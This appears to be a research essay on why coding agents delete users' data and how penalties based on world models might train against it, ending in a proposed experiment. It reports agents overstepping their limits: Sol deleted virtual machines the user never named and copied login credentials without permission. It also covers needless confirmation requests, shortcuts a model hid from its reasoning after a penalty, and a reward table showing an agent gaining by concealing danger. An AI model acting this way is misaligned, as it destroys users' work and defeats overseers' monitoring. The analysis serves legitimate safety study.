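According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, a second-hand summary, OpenAI later added reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour, told Codex not to reuse system variables such as $HOME and strengthened its automatic checks on dangerous deletions. The summary contains no description of the new training tasks and no before-and-after scores, so the effect of this training is unknown.

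Agents that run in a sandbox still need such training. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of an agent that alters a locally installed code formatter. The change stays within the permitted folder, but the user's editor may later run the altered program outside the sandbox. OpenAI uses the sandbox to limit what the agent can reach and training to influence what it does within those limits.

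### What the system card had already reported

OpenAI had reported a related problem in the GPT-5.6 card before the deletions became public. It found that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the absolute rates were low. The increase included severity 3 actions, which a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. One example of a severity 3 action is deleting data from cloud storage without approval.

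In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a larger one). Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking. It stopped their running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost. In another case, Sol needed access to some cloud files and copied stored login credentials to another machine without permission.

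OpenAI attributes this behaviour to eagerness to finish and a habit of treating anything the user has not clearly forbidden as allowed. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at high reasoning effort is partly responsible, and it found that instructions emphasising persistence could make the problem worse. In the card, OpenAI advises users to supervise the agent during long tasks.

The method behind these findings resembles part of the world-model proposal. OpenAI took recordings of its staff using coding agents, cut each one off partway and had Sol continue from there. Sol's new tool calls could have changed live systems, so another model simulated the responses. The simulator had a copy of the codebase in its original state, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, read-only connections to other systems, and the original recording. A monitor then graded the severity of any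 misbehaviour.

To test the simulator's realism, OpenAI asked a copy of Sol to tell real recordings from simulated ones. It picked the simulated one 42 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 50 per cent. This is a good result for realism, but a simulated response can look convincing and still be wrong about which files a command deleted.

OpenAI used the simulator and the monitor to evaluate Sol. The card does not describe using their results as a penalty in training.

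### Prediction, caution or coverage

The home-directory deletions began with a wrong prediction. By Sottiaux's account, the agent was trying to remove a temporary folder, so it presumably predicted that the command would do that. Making the agent put more weight on preserving users' files would not necessarily have helped, because it did not predict that the command would delete any.

Accidents with other agents show the same weakness. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a Claude Code agent that was told to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to locations elsewhere on the disk. When the agent cleaned up, it followed the junctions into the live files and deleted 48,218 of them in under two minutes. The instruction was clear, but the agent had misjudged what its command would delete.

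Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a case in which general knowledge of the danger did not prevent the deletion. Claude Opus 4.8 was testing a script that was supposed to refuse dangerous deletions. The test correctly identified the home directory as a dangerous target, but the clean-up step reused the variable that held the directory's path and deleted the directory. To predict this, a world model would have had to track the value of one variable over a few steps.

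Caution still matters when a prediction is uncertain. Before deleting $HOME, an agent could print the path in the variable, which takes one harmless command. An agent that routinely checks does not need to predict every result correctly. In the virtual machine case, the main failure was probably a lack of caution. Sol had recognized that it had not found the machines the user named, and it could have checked with the user before choosing others.

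Training had not corrected either fault because it did not cover the relevant situations. The published descriptions say that agents were rewarded for preserving edits that a simulated user made during a task, but they do not mention redefined variables, temporary home directories or tests that might connect to a live database. The poor scores for undoing long sessions also suggest that learning to protect data in one situation does not reliably carry over to others.

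The best explanation for the home-directory deletions is therefore that the agent wrongly predicted what its command would do. A world model could have corrected that prediction, but the agent would have learned from the correction only if such a command had come up in training. The penalty would then have made commands of that kind less likely, even if the agent never learned exactly why they were dangerous. OpenAI reportedly decided to add more reinforcement learning, which is consistent with training having missed such commands but does not prove that this caused the deletions.

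### Three methods that come close

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) presents a way to align language models using the predicted long-term effects of their advice. A language model describes what might happen if people acted on a response, and these projections guide the model towards responses with better consequences. The method improved results by more than 20 per cent on the paper's test of 100 situations in which an apparently harmless request could lead indirectly to harm. On existing safety benchmarks, its responses won on average over 70 per cent of comparisons with strong baselines.

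This resembles the proposal in that predicted harm influences what the model learns to do. However, the model gives advice instead of running commands, and the predicted events concern society. A designer can check what a command does in a disposable copy of a server, but nobody can check most of these events that way.

DyMo (2025), short for dynamics modelling, trains an agent both to write tool calls and to predict the state of the environment after each one. The trained agent can then generate several possible calls, predict their results and carry out the most promising one, or decline to act if none looks reliable. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models use software tools correctly, DyMo raised success rates and reduced hallucinations.

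DyMo aims to make the agent's calls correct, but it doesn't separately penalize calls that the agent predicts will do harm. Its predictions could be used for such a penalty, although penalizing an agent based on its own predictions creates another problem.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains agents to use tools safely over several steps, without a learned model of the environment. Its method, MOSAIC, has the agent plan, check whether the next step is safe, and then act or refuse. During reinforcement learning, a judge compares pairs of rollouts, and the preferred one earns more reward. A comparison can separate rollouts that a simple score would treat alike, such as one where the agent refuses a harmful task at once and one where it refuses only after opening a file of passwords.

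The experiments used the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Phi-4. MOSAIC reduced harmful behaviour by up to 50 per cent and raised refusals of harmful tasks by more than 20 per cent in tests where an attacker had planted malicious instructions. Performance on harmless tasks stayed the same or improved. The tests concentrated on harmful requests, attacks and leaks of private data. An agent that deletes the wrong folder while doing a legitimate job is a different problem because there may be no suspicious request to refuse.

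### Too many questions

A small cost for each question discourages an agent from asking about everything, but the agent may still ask too often if the penalty is large. Suppose a deletion has a probability p of destroying something valuable, the penalty for doing so is λ, and each question to the user costs k. If the user always gives the right answer, asking first is better whenever

pλ > k

If the penalty is 0.5 for a destructive action and 0.02 for each question, the agent should ask when the risk is above 4 per cent. If the penalty for a destructive action is raised to 5, the threshold falls to 0.4 per cent. The agent would then ask before every deletion if its world model gave even harmless ones a risk of 1 per cent.

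Models already ask needless questions. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, earlier research found that GPT-5.1 Thinking made unnecessary requests for confirmation, which the card groups with deceptive behaviour. The GPT-5.6 card includes tasks in which an agent may try to avoid work by asking for permission, even though the instructions are clear and no rule requires confirmation.

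OpenAI's main approach for agents that operate computers has been to let developers adjust when the agent asks for confirmation. It trains the model to follow both a general policy for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy written by the developer in the prompt. A shop could require confirmation for every payment, while a developer working on a disposable server could require none for deletions. Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for confirmations in general. These scores do not distinguish missing confirmations from needless ones.

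A penalty that counts only unauthorised harm could use the same idea. If each training task states the user's policy, the agent has a reason to read it, because the policy determines whether a deletion is penalised. Training also needs many tasks in which the user wants an alarming command to be run, such as one that removes an old database after a successful migration.

### Penalising what the agent writes

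Training could also make an agent harder to monitor. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. If training penalises an agent for writing that a command will destroy data, the agent can avoid the penalty by leaving that sentence out and running the command anyway.

Google reported a similar accident in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, it applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning by mistake. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 per cent less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

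The shortcuts in Google's case were not irreversible actions, but the incentive would be the same. Suppose an agent earns 1 for freeing disk space, and the training software subtracts 0.5 whenever the agent itself predicts that a backup will be lost:

| What the agent does | What it predicts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the backup | The backup will be lost | 0.5 |
| Deletes the backup | Nothing important will be lost | 1 |
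| Deletes the backup | No prediction | 1 |
| Takes the careful route | Nothing important will be lost | 0.81 |

The agent gets the highest reward by deleting the backup and either denying the danger or not mentioning it. A penalty based on a separate world model's prediction removes this particular incentive. If that model receives only the server's state and the proposed command, the reward for deleting the backup is 0.5 whatever the agent writes, and the careful route gets the highest reward.

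This separation is harder to maintain when the same weights both act and predict, as in DyMo, because penalising an action may also change how the model makes predictions. One precaution is to freeze a copy of the predictor before training and use only that copy to set the penalty. The software can also keep rewarding the agent for accurate predictions, checked against real results in a disposable environment. It has to count a missing prediction as a failed one, or the agent can still gain by not making predictions.

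OpenAI's monitor grades the severity of misaligned behaviour using the agent's reasoning, so using those grades as penalties would again reward an agent for sounding harmless. OpenAI found that Sol describes planned deletions and reversions more explicitly than GPT-5.5, which made destructive behaviour much easier for a monitor to detect. Training on the monitor's grades could remove this advantage. It would be safer to base the penalty on predicted changes to the server and use the reasoning only for monitoring.

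Even this does not guarantee honest reasoning, because an agent that learns to avoid an action may also learn to avoid the thoughts that usually come before it. A designer would have to measure whether the agent still mentions dangers after training.

### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, the parts of the full proposal exist only in separate systems. SafeDojo trains a robot policy in a world model and penalises it for collisions. GPAgentBench-2K checks a language-model agent's medical decisions against recorded answers and penalises unsafe ones. DyMo predicts the results of tool calls, and OpenAI has a simulator for coding agents and a monitor for severe misbehaviour. An experiment combining these parts could run on disposable Linux servers, where researchers can let accidents happen and count them.

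Each server would contain ordinary files, a working database, old logs and backups of varying quality. The tasks would be routine, such as freeing disk space, cleaning up temporary folders, running tests and moving a database. Some would allow a destructive shortcut, such as deleting a folder that holds the only copy of something. Others would require deletions that look just as dangerous but are harmless. The agent could use read-only commands to tell the difference.

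The constraint should be narrow enough for software to check. A state could violate it if data the user did not agree to delete no longer has a copy that the agent or user can restore within an hour. On the real disposable servers, the software would test this by restoring the data. During training, a checker would apply the same rule to the state the world model predicts.

The world model would learn from recordings of other disposable servers, including several hundred accidents. The agent would then train on its predictions, with the flagged commands never running for real. Five groups of agents, with the same starting weights and the same number of training steps, would separate the possible causes of any improvement:

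| Training | Purpose of the comparison |
|---|---|
| Task reward in the world model, no penalty | Measures the effect of simulated practice alone |
| Task reward minus a penalty for predicted violations | Tests the full proposal |
| The same number of penalties, placed on deletions at random | Shows whether the agent learns more than a general reluctance to delete |
| Penalties for real violations in disposable copies | Shows how much the world model's errors matter |
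| No penalty, but the same world model as a shield when the agent is at work | Compares training with blocking |

A sixth group could train with a simulated user and no world model, as the Codex agents did.

In the main test, researchers would run all the trained agents on new disposable servers. They would switch off the shield for every group except the shield group, so that the results reflected the agent's own behaviour. They would count destructive actions, correctly completed tasks, needless questions and refusals of harmless deletions. They would also compare the world model's risk recall before and after training on the commands that the trained agent prefers, since the agent may have learned to exploit the model's errors. They would also check how often the agent's reasoning mentions a danger before a destructive command.

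Some kinds of accident should appear only in the final test. For example, if training includes deleted backups but no junctions or redefined home directories, testing the agent on the latter two would show whether it had learned to check what a command will affect or only to avoid familiar mistakes.

The number of test tasks needed depends on how often the agent destroys something. Detecting a fall in the destruction rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent would take about 4,700 tasks per group, for an 80 per cent chance of success at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the tasks are difficult enough for the unpenalised agent to destroy something 20 per cent of the time, about 200 per group would be enough to detect a fall to 10 per cent. Researchers could start with the harder tasks because they require fewer tests, but the results wouldn't establish how safe the agent is in ordinary work. Researchers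 would also need to repeat the training several times, because a difference between one training run of each agent could be due to chance.

The comparison with random penalties would be the most informative. If agents trained with predicted penalties destroyed less data than agents trained with random ones, while completing as many tasks and asking no more questions, they would have learned which deletions to avoid.
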